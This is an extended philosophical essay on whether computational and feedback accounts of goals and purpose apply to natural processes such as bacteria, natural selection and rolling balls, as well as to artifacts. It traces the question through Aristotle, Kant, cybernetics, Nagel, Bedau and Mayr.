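# Do computational accounts of purpose apply to natural processes as well as artificial ones?

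## What the objection says and what the reply claims

Teleology is the study of goals and purposes, and of explanations that appeal to them. "She went out to buy milk" is such an explanation, and nobody finds it puzzling, since a person can have milk in mind. People also explain hearts, thermostats and homing missiles by what they are for or what they are heading towards, but it is less clear what makes those explanations true. One answer is that a process has a goal because of the algorithm it runs or the outcome it computes its way towards, and needs no wish, soul or conscious plan. Critics of this computational account object that it fits things engineers build, such as thermostats and programs, but leaves out organisms, evolution and rivers. Defenders usually reply that one can treat any physical process as an algorithm.

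Bolender, a philosopher who asks whether a process can be computational in its own right, starts from the dictionary definition of an algorithm as a procedure that breaks down into steps. An algorithm doesn't need electronics. Long division is one, and so is finding a name in a telephone book by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating with the half that remains.

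A function is what a part or a tool is for, and so what it can fail to do. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives the example of the metal strip in a thermostat. Its function is to gauge temperature, and a strip that has rusted solid fails to do so. A useful effect is not necessarily a function. Noses hold up glasses, but a nose too small for glasses has not failed at anything. A goal is an outcome that a process is heading towards, according to some account of it, whether or not anything in the process represents that outcome. Goals and functions often occur together, but not always. As Tugby points out, a coat peg has a function but is too simple to have a goal, and an organism's overall goal need not be the function of anything, because there may be no larger system that it serves.

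Four cases will do most of the work from here on.

The thermostat is the familiar one. A strip of two bonded metals bends as the room warms, and at a certain angle it breaks an electrical contact and the heating stops. When the room cools the strip straightens, the contact closes and the heating starts again. (Engineers call such a loop feedback.)

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient does something similar with chemistry. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by random tumbles. Receptors on its surface bind sugar, and reactions inside the cell in effect compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds before. When the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations.

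In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Over many generations, populations come to fit their surroundings. A ball rolling into a valley loses energy to friction and stops at the lowest point. If something pushes it part of the way up the side, it rolls back.

A computational account fits the thermostat easily. We can write down the rule it follows, which is to heat when the temperature is below 20 degrees and otherwise stop, and point to the parts that carry it out. The bacterium seems much the same, except that nobody wrote its rule. Natural selection is easy to describe as a procedure, but nothing in it compares a population with a target. The ball seems to fall outside the account because it has no rule that it could follow incorrectly. Yet it reaches the bottom from many starting points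 and returns there when disturbed, which is much of what impresses people about the thermostat.

### Omission and borrowing

Two different charges go under the name of the scope objection, and an answer to one may do nothing for the other.

One version of the objection is that computational accounts of purpose leave out natural processes. On this view, "algorithm" and "program" are words for things that people write and machines run, so an account of goals in those terms covers thermostats but not bacteria or natural selection. The account may still be correct about machines. Someone who raises this objection wants the account extended, or wants its defenders to admit that it is only a theory of machines.

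The other objection goes deeper because it applies to the thermostat itself. It charges that the computational account borrows the thermostat's goal from a person. Suppose somebody wanted a room at 20 degrees, bought a device that someone else had designed for that purpose, and turned the dial. On this view, 20 degrees is the goal, and not merely the temperature at which the room settles, because the person at the dial wanted it. But then the algorithm has not explained the goal, and the person's goal now needs an account. If that account is a second algorithm, in the person's brain, the critic can ask whose wish makes that algorithm's outcome a goal. If people have goals in some other way, then algorithms are not what makes anything a goal. On this reading, a computational account explains no goals at all, natural or artificial.

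The charge of borrowing rests on a distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose, which Auguste Nahas (2025) illustrates with a knife in *Organisms as Agents*. The knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from whoever made it or uses it. Organisms, by contrast, appear to be directed at their own growth, survival and reproduction through their own activity. Nahas argues that a tradition of twentieth-century thought about purpose relies on what he calls the artifact model, which treats organisms as if they were designed devices and takes the likeness to be enough to explain why they seem purposive. He thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards, because devices have purposes only as a result of agents having them, and so nobody can analyse the purposes of agents by studying devices.

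Richard Kennaway gives a compact version of a good reply to this in a comment under Nora_Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), an essay on an exchange of letters between the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Alex Rosenberg. Kennaway proposes that a purpose is the reference input of a control system, the value towards which the system pushes whatever it measures. He grants that the designer's purpose came first, but holds that once someone has built and installed the thermostat, the purpose is physically present in it. A random rock has no purpose because it is not part of a control system. The reply separates how a goal got into a thing from what it is for the goal to be there now. Many properties work this way. When a blacksmith sharpens a blade, for example, the sharpness then belongs to the blade.

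A thermostat that an electrician has wired backwards shows how far this goes. It heats the room when the room is warm, driving the temperature as high as the boiler allows. Its owner will call it broken. But if the goal is whatever the installed mechanism pushes towards, the device works very well towards a new goal, a hot room. Both descriptions seem right, and the two terms defined above allow both. "Broken" concerns the function, which comes from the maker and the owner. The goal, in the thin sense of an outcome that the process works towards, has changed with the wiring. So the charge of borrowing is strong against anyone who claims that the algorithm alone settles what a machine is *for*, but much weaker against someone who claims only that it settles where the machine is heading. A critic can still object, as Nahas does, that the thin sense leaves out what needed explaining, namely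 an agent to whom the goal belongs.

The word "intrinsic" can confuse here because it has two senses. Tugby says that, on accounts inspired by feedback machines, goal-directedness is largely an intrinsic feature of a system, meaning that it depends on how the system behaves, whatever people want from it. In that sense the miswired thermostat has its goal intrinsically. The charge of borrowing concerns intrinsic *purpose*, which must come from the thing's own activity, and few people would say that a thermostat has purpose of that kind.

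### Art and nature in Aristotle and Kant

The distinction between made things and natural things is much older than computers, but it hardly existed for Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026), Plato held that a divine craftsman made the universe and all the living beings in it, using eternal Forms as models. If that were so, every process would be artificial and the charge of omission could not arise.

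In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes natural things from artificial ones by where their changes originate. Natural things have within themselves a source of movement and rest, of growth and alteration. A bed or a coat has such a source only insofar as it consists of wood or wool, not insofar as it is a bed or a coat. Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon to illustrate this. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would become wood, not a bed. Beds do not produce other beds the way human beings produce other human beings.

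Aristotle's list of natural things includes earth, fire, air and water, and his example of something that happens by nature is fire moving upwards. His distinction is therefore not the one a modern reader expects, between organisms and everything else. A stone ball rolling downhill counts as natural because it has its own source of motion, while a thermostat is an artifact, like a bed. So for Aristotle, an account of goals that leaves out nature leaves out the rolling ball as well as living things such as bacteria.

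In the eighth chapter of the same book, Aristotle argues that nature acts for ends, and he begins with a strong objection. The objection is that rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water, not in order to make the corn grow, though the corn grows as a result. Perhaps teeth are similar. The front ones may come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, and animals whose parts happened to suit them survived while the rest perished, as Empedocles had suggested. Aristotle answers that things come about either by coincidence or for an end. Since coincidences are rare and teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, he concludes that teeth are for an end.

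This argument overlooks processes that are regular without being either a coincidence or a means to an end. In natural selection, the survival of better-fitting variants, which Aristotle mentions only to dismiss, reliably produces well-fitted teeth with no end in view. The argument also implies more than most people would accept. Aristotle himself says that nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, so on a literal reading winter rain is purposive. The ball reaches the valley floor every time too, so regularity by itself is far too weak a test for goals, and the same problem arises when the test is an algorithm.

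Other parts of his case have lasted better, including his claim that ends do not require deliberation. Spiders spin webs and swallows build nests without inquiry, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He says that even craft does not involve deliberation, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, "it would produce the same results by nature". This is surprisingly close to Kennaway's point about the thermostat, that the ordering principle has to be in the thing, but nobody has to think about it while it works.

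Aristotle also sets two limits on what counts as an end. First, the last stage of a change is its end only if it is also the best. He mocks a poet who called death the end for the sake of which a man was born. Second, a useful result is not always an end. A stone that falls and strikes a man did not fall in order to strike him, and a tripod that lands on its feet, ready to serve as a seat, did not fall for that purpose. Similarly, the fact that an algorithm stops in a particular state does not by itself show whether stopping there was its purpose. Readers of Aristotle disagree about how much these limits exclude. Tugby reports that many take every causal power in Aristotle's world to be directed at an end, including those of lifeless things.

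In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant uses three objects to work out what it takes for something in nature to count as a purpose. The first is a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently deserted country. Anyone who finds it will conclude that a rational being drew it, because wind, sea and animals are so unlikely to have done so. The hexagon is a purpose, but it is a product of art rather than of nature.

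Kant gives three reasons why a tree is different. First, it produces other trees of its kind. Second, it produces itself as an individual, because it grows by converting matter into a material of its own before adding it, rather than just accumulating matter. Third, its parts sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also support the tree, so a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves will die.

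In a watch, one wheel moves another, and each is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel *produces* another. A watch does not make more watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. The cause of its parts and their form lies outside it, in a maker who had an idea of the whole.

Kant draws two conditions from these examples. In any purpose, the parts are possible only through their relation to the whole, and a watch meets that condition as well as a tree does. In a *natural* purpose, the parts must also produce one another, so that each is both cause and effect of the others' form. Only "an organised and self-organising being" qualifies. A machine has the power to move, but an organism can also form itself. Kant explicitly excludes rivers and mountains. Rivers help inland peoples to trade, and mountains store the snow that feeds the rivers, but their usefulness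 to other things gives us no reason to see a purpose in them. The bacterium easily passes Kant's test, because it builds and maintains the receptors and motors it uses to find food, while the ball and the thermostat fail. Natural selection is harder to classify, because a changing population is made up of self-producing things but is not clearly one itself.

Kant's two conditions don't separate how a thing's parts are related from whether an outside mind planned it. They therefore leave open whether a machine that built and repaired its own parts to an engineer's design would have a purpose of its own, a question that matters more now than it did in 1790. Such a machine would be organised like the tree, though it was designed, as the watch was. Someone who thinks organisation is what matters should say that it has its own purpose, while someone persuaded that a designed thing only borrows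 its purpose from its designer should say that it doesn't.

Kant calls the idea of a natural purpose regulative and not constitutive, meaning that it guides how we investigate organisms but does not state a property that we know them to have. Anatomists need the maxim that nothing in an animal is in vain, but relying on it does not show them that someone intended the animal. Kant even allows that an understanding higher than ours might be able to explain organisms by mechanical causes alone. Purposiveness therefore belongs to how beings like us have to judge certain things. Still, we may not judge whatever we like in this way. The organisation of a tree forces the judgement on us, but the shape of a river bed does not.

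### What the algorithmic reply has to show

The algorithmic reply answers the objection that computational accounts of purpose leave something out by extending those accounts to natural processes. The reply has a weak form and a strong form, and people who use it tend to drift between them.

In its weak form, the reply claims that algorithms can *describe* natural processes. That is true, and a rolling ball shows how easy the claim is to satisfy. A standard procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve is to start anywhere, measure the slope, take a step downhill in proportion to it, and repeat. If h(x) is the height at position x and h′(x) is the slope, each step replaces x with x − s·h′(x), where s sets the length of the step. In a valley with height x²/2, the slope at x is x, so with s at one half, a start at 8 leads to 4, then 2, then 1, and on towards 0, the bottom. If a ball rolls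 through something as thick as honey, its speed is always proportional to the slope, and the same formula predicts its path when the steps are short enough. An ordinary ball builds up momentum and overshoots, and so does a version of the procedure that includes momentum.

But a description of this sort doesn't give the ball a goal on a computational account, because the account ties goals to the algorithm that a process *runs*. Meteorologists describe storms with programs, and nobody infers that a storm is computing its own path. A defender could drop this requirement and count anything that an algorithm can describe as having a goal. Then the ball has a goal, but so do the storm, a cooling cup of tea and a rusting nail, and learning that something has a goal tells us nothing about it. A third response to the weak form is to say, roughly as Kant does, that talk of goals is only a way of judging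 things, so it needs only a way of describing them. This response still needs some equivalent of Kant's restriction to explain why the description is needed in some cases but not in others.

In its strong form, the reply is that natural processes really do run algorithms, as a laptop does. This is the version that would extend the account to nature. It also has some force against the charge that such goals are borrowed, since nobody made the bacterium. If the bacterium has a goal because it runs an algorithm, it didn't borrow that goal from anyone. A critic like Nahas will answer that running an algorithm never gave the thermostat its goal, so finding one in the bacterium doesn't settle whether the bacterium has a goal. Still, the critic then has to say what else about the bacterium makes the sugar its goal.

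The strong form needs a standard for when a physical system runs an algorithm, or "implements" it, as philosophers say, and its defenders face a dilemma in setting one. If an algorithm is something that an author writes in a notation for a machine to execute, then nature is excluded by definition and the charge of omission stands. If any process counts so long as it can be divided into steps that each lead to the next, then the ball counts, but so does everything else. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, similarly objects that theories of computation have little explanatory use when they are very liberal about which physical systems compute.

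Few people will mind if an account of purpose excludes the ball, but excluding the bacterium would be a serious failure. Defenders need a standard that separates the two, and the bacterium's internal parts suggest one. Some parts register the concentration of sugar, and others respond to what those parts register. If the receptors are blocked, the gradient is still there, but the cell no longer climbs it. The ball has no such parts. The slope pushes it directly, and nothing in the ball could be disabled to make it respond wrongly to the slope. A standard that requires such parts includes the thermostat and the bacterium and excludes the ball. Unfortunately, it also seems to exclude natural selection, since no part of a population registers how well the population fits its surroundings. A reply that succeeds for one natural case may therefore fail for another.

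Philosophers discussed this difficulty with the ball before anyone put it in terms of algorithms. As Tugby recounts, if a goal-directed system is one that reaches the same state from different starting points and despite disturbances, then a ball in a bowl qualifies, and so does a pendulum that comes back to rest after a gust of wind sets it swinging. Most defenders of such accounts added conditions to exclude these cases, usually by requiring distinct inner parts that make separate contributions. Tugby is not sure they needed to. One could accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree, since it returns only from within the bowl, and that a homing missile is goal-directed to a much higher degree. Some recent accounts aim for complete generality. Daniel McShea and his colleagues, for instance, hold that a thing is goal-directed when a larger field around it guides it, as a chemical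 gradient guides cells in an embryo, and they mean this to cover both living and non-living things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found that account too permissive to make sense of biological teleology.

The appeal to degrees is stronger than it first sounds. Everything has a temperature, yet stating a thing's temperature is informative because temperature has a scale and a way of measuring it. "The ball has a goal" could be informative in the same way, but only if someone specifies what the scale measures. The range of disturbances from which a system recovers is not enough on its own. A ball in a crater a kilometre wide returns after pushes of hundreds of metres, while a thermostat with a weak heater cannot keep a room warm on a cold night, so this measure would rank the ball as more goal-directed than the thermostat.

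## Feedback machines as the model of purpose, 1943 to 1977

The way a system recovers from a push might distinguish a thermostat from a ball in a crater, even if the range of pushes it recovers from cannot. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that what matters is whether a thing uses the gap between its current state and its goal to correct itself. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact* recounts that the anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the essay "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

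### Energy, goals and feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any externally detectable change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It considers only how the thing's outputs relate to its inputs, not what the thing is made of or how its parts fit together.

They then divide behaviour four times. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. By feedback they mean only negative feedback, which holds back an output that would otherwise overshoot. Engineers also use the word when an amplifier returns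 some of its output as input and so strengthens the signal. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object steers by where its target will be.

| Case | Where it falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown stone | Passive | All its energy comes from the throw |
| Soaring bird | Passive | It controls energy that stays outside it |
| Roulette wheel | Not purposeful | Its makers designed it to have no goal |
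| Clock | Not purposeful | It runs in an orderly way, but towards no particular final condition |
| Gun | Not purposeful | People use it for a purpose, but it will fire at random just as well |
| Snake striking at a frog | Purposeful, without feedback | The strike is too fast for its eyes to correct |
| Amoeba | Feedback, not predictive | It follows the source of a stimulus and does not anticipate |
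| Cat chasing a mouse | Feedback, predictive | It runs to where the mouse is going to be |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Feedback; some such machines predict and others do not | Signals from the target steer it |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies predictions by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to foresee the stone's path as well. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because it can smell only how near the source is. The paper conjectures that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates them from humans.

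Some machines therefore count as purposeful and others do not. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines have purposes, but it calls the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful because reaching a target is part of how it works. The objection that computational accounts of purpose leave out natural processes has little force against this one. It covers a bacterium moving up a sugar gradient, just as it covers the amoeba, without stretching the meaning of "purpose".

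The table also excludes the ball rolling into a valley, though for a poor reason. The ball is passive, so the question of its purpose never comes up. But the paper gives soaring flight as an example of passive behavior, which makes a vulture gliding down to a carcass passive too, even though it corrects its course by sight the whole way. Whether a thing supplies its own energy seems to have little to do with whether it has a goal.

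The phrase "may be interpreted" is another weak point, as the authors knew. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends it by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order. Stimulating the motor area of the brain produces a movement but, the paper suggests, no purpose. It concludes that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This argument supports attributing purpose to people, but not to torpedoes. For a torpedo, the case for purpose depends on feedback, which an observer can test for without opening the casing. The torpedo turns if its target moves after launch, whereas a snake's strike, which has no feedback once it has begun, misses if the frog moves.

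Feedback also gave Rosenblueth and colleagues their best evidence that one analysis applies to both machines and animals. Suppose that a machine steers towards a moving light, and that each correction subtracts k times the present error, leaving 1 − k times that error. With k at 0.5, each correction halves the error. With k at 2.5, the machine overshoots, and an error of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27, until the machine misses the light altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, make very similar errors. At rest they show no obvious disorder, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is an analogy, not an experimental result, but it let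 them derive a claim about an organ from a fact about machines, which they could not have done by merely relabelling behaviour.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) claimed that the broad classes of *behaviour* are the same in animals and machines, and that no qualitative difference had appeared "so far". It accepted that the two work differently inside. A television receiver of the time built its picture by scanning one point after another, about 20 million a second, while a human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods side by side. The paper also did not claim that a future goal causes the behaviour that leads to it. A target-seeking torpedo is steered by its current error, and it can be as deterministic as a falling stone.

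### Missing goals and borrowed ones

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) were far too broad. He noted that a perfectly still object counts as behaving if the things around it are moving. This is true but does little to weaken the account, because *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* had already granted that "behaviour" is too broad to be useful until other terms restrict it. A rock among moving things fits only the first row of the table.

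The definition of a goal is more open to objection. A clock that runs down at midnight reaches a definite correlation in time with midnight, as a stray bullet does in space with whatever it hits. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would answer that neither was directed to that end, but they still needed to explain "directed". Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on people's purposes. Requiring feedback excludes these two cases, since no signals from midnight slow the clock and none from the victim steer the bullet.

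Requiring a goal to send signals creates a new difficulty, because signals have to come from something that exists. If a woman goes out to buy milk and the shops have sold out, there is no milk for her to reach a correlation with or receive signals from, yet milk is what she went out for. Similarly, alchemists spent their lives pursuing a substance that doesn't exist. If a goal is an object in the world that guides behaviour towards itself, then they had no goal, which is absurd.

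Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) answered Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Taylor had objected to their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and the idea that a system reaches a final condition. Their central example is a car chasing a man down a road. They ask whether it makes any difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls.

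It makes no difference to the man on the road, at least while the chase lasts, because he should dodge the same way in either case. But the example shows only that the same behaviour is *evidence* of a purpose in both cars. It doesn't show that having the purpose consists in behaving that way, and it doesn't resolve the case of the woman and her milk.

The thermostat provides a better answer. In a house with a weak heater, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the thermostat still works towards 20 because it compares the room's temperature with its own internal setting, not with some warm room elsewhere. If a goal is whatever a system's inner standard specifies, then the goal need not exist, any more than the alchemists' substance did. But an observer can then no longer always identify the goal from outside. If the room never gets above 17 degrees, the thermostat behaves the same whether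 the dial is set to 20 or 25. This answer therefore requires abandoning the behaviourist method and considering the system's structure.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, raised a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that a machine such as the torpedo serves a purpose without having one, because the purpose belongs to whoever launched it. This is the charge of borrowing, and the example of the sharpened blade applies equally as a reply to it. But Jonas had a further reason, which does not depend on who built the machine. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, so the torpedo loses nothing by missing. An organism has to keep going in order to exist at all, because it must constantly replace the material it consists of, and it therefore has something at stake in what it does.

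This difference is real, and the 1943 essay does not account for it. Nahas traces the gap to the behaviourist psychology that came before cybernetics, which was already unclear about whether the purposes it described belonged to the organism or came from elsewhere. Yet even the bacterium can move towards something it does not need. It will climb a gradient of a chemical that binds to its receptors but cannot feed it. Its need for food may explain why such a cell exists and why the climbing matters to it, but what it climbs towards depends on its receptors. Jonas has identified what makes a goal somebody's concern, but a defender of feedback can accept that and still use "goal" for the thing the cell is climbing towards.

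### Can independence exclude the ball?

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, thought the feedback approach was broadly right and tried to state it exactly, first in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in his lectures *Teleology Revisited* (1977). Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel's larger aim was to show that biology doesn't need its own logic of explanation. Physicists also use purposive-sounding language, for instance when they derive a body's path from the principle that some quantity takes an extreme value along it.

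*Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau 1992) sets out Nagel's conditions in detail. Nagel looks for plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from that state. His example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

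A marble in a bowl has both properties. Nagel argued that if almost every process that settles down has a goal, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". He therefore added a third condition. The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

Nagel's condition that displacement and correction be independent appears to separate a heated room from a pendulum or a marble in a bowl, as he wanted. In the room, physics allows the furnace to be off when it is cold or on when it is hot, and if the wire to the thermostat is cut, every combination of temperature and furnace state becomes possible. In contrast, a pendulum of mass m that hangs at an angle θ from the vertical is pulled back by a force mg sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity. Nobody can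 hold the bob at ten degrees and find that the force is missing or points the other way. Likewise, a marble of mass m at position x in a shallow bowl of height h(x) is pushed back towards the bottom by a force of about mg times the slope, h′(x).

But the room's temperature and the furnace's state are not independent in a working thermostat either. When the wire is in place, a room at 15 degrees goes with a burning furnace. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised this kind of objection, and in 1977 Nagel replied by setting aside any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, in which a pair of spinning arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The link between them comes from how somebody has connected the parts, whereas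 the link between a pendulum's angle and the pull on it looks like a law of nature.

Bedau replies that if the bowl were smashed, the marble could be anywhere and nothing would push it back, so here too the link between position and force depends on how the parts fit together. The formula supports him, because g comes from gravity but h depends on the bowl, and a bowl of another shape would give a different force at the same position. As Nagel worded it, then, the condition fails to exclude the marble. It also fails to exclude the pendulum, since the string can be cut.

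Nagel's idea can still work if the test is whether something could change the corrective variable, with the system left intact, while the disturbed variable stays the same. The thermostat passes because a householder can light the furnace by hand at any temperature, and the thermostat will still be there to switch it off. The bacterium passes because a chemist can block its receptors without moving it. The marble and the pendulum fail. Nobody can change the force on the marble, for example, without moving it, reshaping the bowl or changing gravity.

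The test also correctly excludes the pendulums that Bedau devised to defeat looser versions of Nagel's condition. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Another hangs beneath a balloon, so that gravity weakens as it rises. A third has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. All of them have more than one independent variable, and he is surely right that none has acquired a goal. In each, the only things that respond to the bob's position are the forces that the position already fixes. The same is true of his most elaborate machine, which joins two pendulums and has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He uses it against Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct, and it shows that complication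 alone does not produce a goal. If someone added a sensor that strengthened the magnet whenever the bob strayed, it would be much less obvious that the machine had no goal, because it would then be a servomechanism, like the torpedo.

The new wording still counts some things as goal-directed that are neither designed nor alive. In a lake, for example, warm water may give off more vapour, which forms clouds that shade the lake and cool it. Wind can also bring in more cloud while the water stays at the same temperature, so cloud cover and water temperature are independent in the required way, and one compensates for the other. The independence requirement can exclude the ball and the pendulum, but it still admits the lake, and few people would say that a lake aims to stay cool.

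Suppes reports that Nagel, in the 1961 book, left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes has an objective basis or depends on the perspective of whoever is analysing the system. Nagel recalled that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and dropped the idea as physics improved. By 1977 he was also resisting Ernst Mayr's rival proposal that a process has a goal when a program controls it. Bedau gives good reasons to reject the view that a goal is simply an equilibrium somebody cares about. Organisms that no one has discovered presumably have goals already, and a marble does not acquire a goal because someone cares whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

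### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau thinks that feedback accounts of purpose leave out value, rather than some further feature of a system's structure. In his view, a system that keeps returning to some state has a goal only if returning there is of value to something, or at least if a suitable person believed or intended that it would be. The woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine, while a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone.

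He supports this with two imagined cases. In one, a creature's sense of balance depends on an organ containing a marble-like object in a bowl-like hollow. In the other, a person sets a marble in a bowl on a table to see how steady the table is. The marble moves just as it did before, but he says it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Its surroundings are also more complex, but he denies that this makes the difference, because a bowl-like system could be part of a complicated solar system without either having a goal.

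The marble has clearly gained the function of keeping balance, and it could fail at that, for example by sticking. It is less clear that the marble has gained a goal. Bedau claims only that it is now *part* of a goal-directed system, and the creature had the goal of staying upright in any case. His example is good evidence that functions depend on value, but it leaves open whether goals do.

The miswired thermostat from the previous section suggests that some goals depend on neither benefit nor intention. The heat it produces is good for nobody, and nobody intended it, so on the value account the device has no goal. But anyone predicting what it will do when a window blows open should expect it to respond as if a hot room were its target. A defender of the value account can reply that the device only behaves as if it had a goal, but then the dispute is partly about what the word "goal" means.

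Requiring value doesn't rule out the lake either. If the lake contains fish that die in warm water, its cooling is good for them, though it seems no more purposive than before. Bedau can allow for this, because he offers value as a necessary condition and says that it must play the right role. But we would need to know what that role is to tell the lake from the thermostat.

Bedau calls a thing "good for" a beneficiary when the beneficiary has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it, and the thing promotes them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady inflow of water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Most people will agree about both cases, but Bedau admits that explaining the difference would take a theory of value. If the explanation were that plants strive to survive, it would rest on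 goals again. Bedau replies that a circle of this kind can still be informative, as it is with other families of concepts that depend on one another. That may be so, but it is of little use to someone who hoped to define goals in terms of feedback or algorithms alone, since we can't tell from a thing's wiring or program whether it has interests.

The feedback account is therefore limited but still useful. For example, some torpedoes steer by the noise of a ship's propellers. A crew that knows this can tow a noisemaker behind the ship, and the torpedo will follow the noisemaker. The crew can predict this without a theory of value because what the torpedo corrects for is a fact about the machine. The torpedo's makers, though, will call the result a miss. The feedback account cannot explain what went wrong, because the torpedo closed in on the source of the noise, as its feedback mechanism was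 supposed to make it do. An explanation also has to include the torpedo's purpose, which was to sink ships.

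## Genetic programs and natural selection as an algorithm, 1958 to 1995

For a while, cautious biologists would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them, because that seemed to imply that a future event caused the turtle's behavior. Colin Pittendrigh, writing about adaptation in 1958, thought this caution was a mistake, since saying that a mechanism works towards an end describes the mechanism without saying what drives it. He suggested calling such systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could describe them as working towards ends without seeming to believe that the ends cause the means. Hennig, who has traced some uses of the word, notes that Pittendrigh suggested it only in passing, and that it had appeared in a very similar sense some twenty years before.

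The word "teleonomy" did not explain how a turtle manages to come ashore to lay its eggs, and biologists used the word in different ways. George Williams used it for the study of what traits are for, while Jacques Monod used it for a purpose or "project" that he attributed to every living thing. Ernst Mayr, a prominent evolutionary biologist, applied it to goal-directed processes controlled by a program, which brought the computational account of goals into biology.

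### Mayr's programs

Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, called a process teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", and defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it to an end. He chiefly had genetic programs in mind. Nahas describes natural selection as writing and editing these programs over many generations, and each organism as reading its own as it develops. Mayr used this account to defend saying that the wood thrush migrates in order to escape the winter. Philosophers had often wanted biologists to say instead that it migrates and thereby escapes the winter, but Mayr replied that this leaves out why the bird migrates at all, which is that a program governs its flight. He believed that his account solved the problem of teleology completely.

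A program of this sort is a material thing that exists before the process it guides. What steers the thrush is already inside it, so nothing in the future has to act on the bird. This also explains how behaviour can be directed at something absent or nonexistent, such as the missing milk or the alchemists' substance, which was a problem for the feedback theorists of 1943. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish can still be heading for the stream if its instructions specify the stream. Mayr thought feedback makes a process more accurate, but he held that the mechanism that starts the process is what characterises goal-seeking.

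Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end without a program. A stone falls until it hits the ground, hot iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and a river runs to the sea. He held that these processes have endpoints but no goals, because natural laws alone take them there. The ball rolling into a valley is clearly teleomatic too, whereas Mayr counted the swimming of bacteria as teleonomic.

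The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels asked why we shouldn't say that a stone is programmed to fall, since anyone who lets go of it can predict that it will. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, answered that she would then have to say that a stone that falls in the mountains and kills a person was programmed to kill. That answer is poor, because she only has to say it was programmed to fall. His answer about radioactive decay, which Nagel had used to make the same point as Engels, is better. All uranium decays by the same laws, while programs are highly specific and often unique. Two birds made of the same kinds of molecule may fly to different continents, so they must differ in something besides their chemistry.

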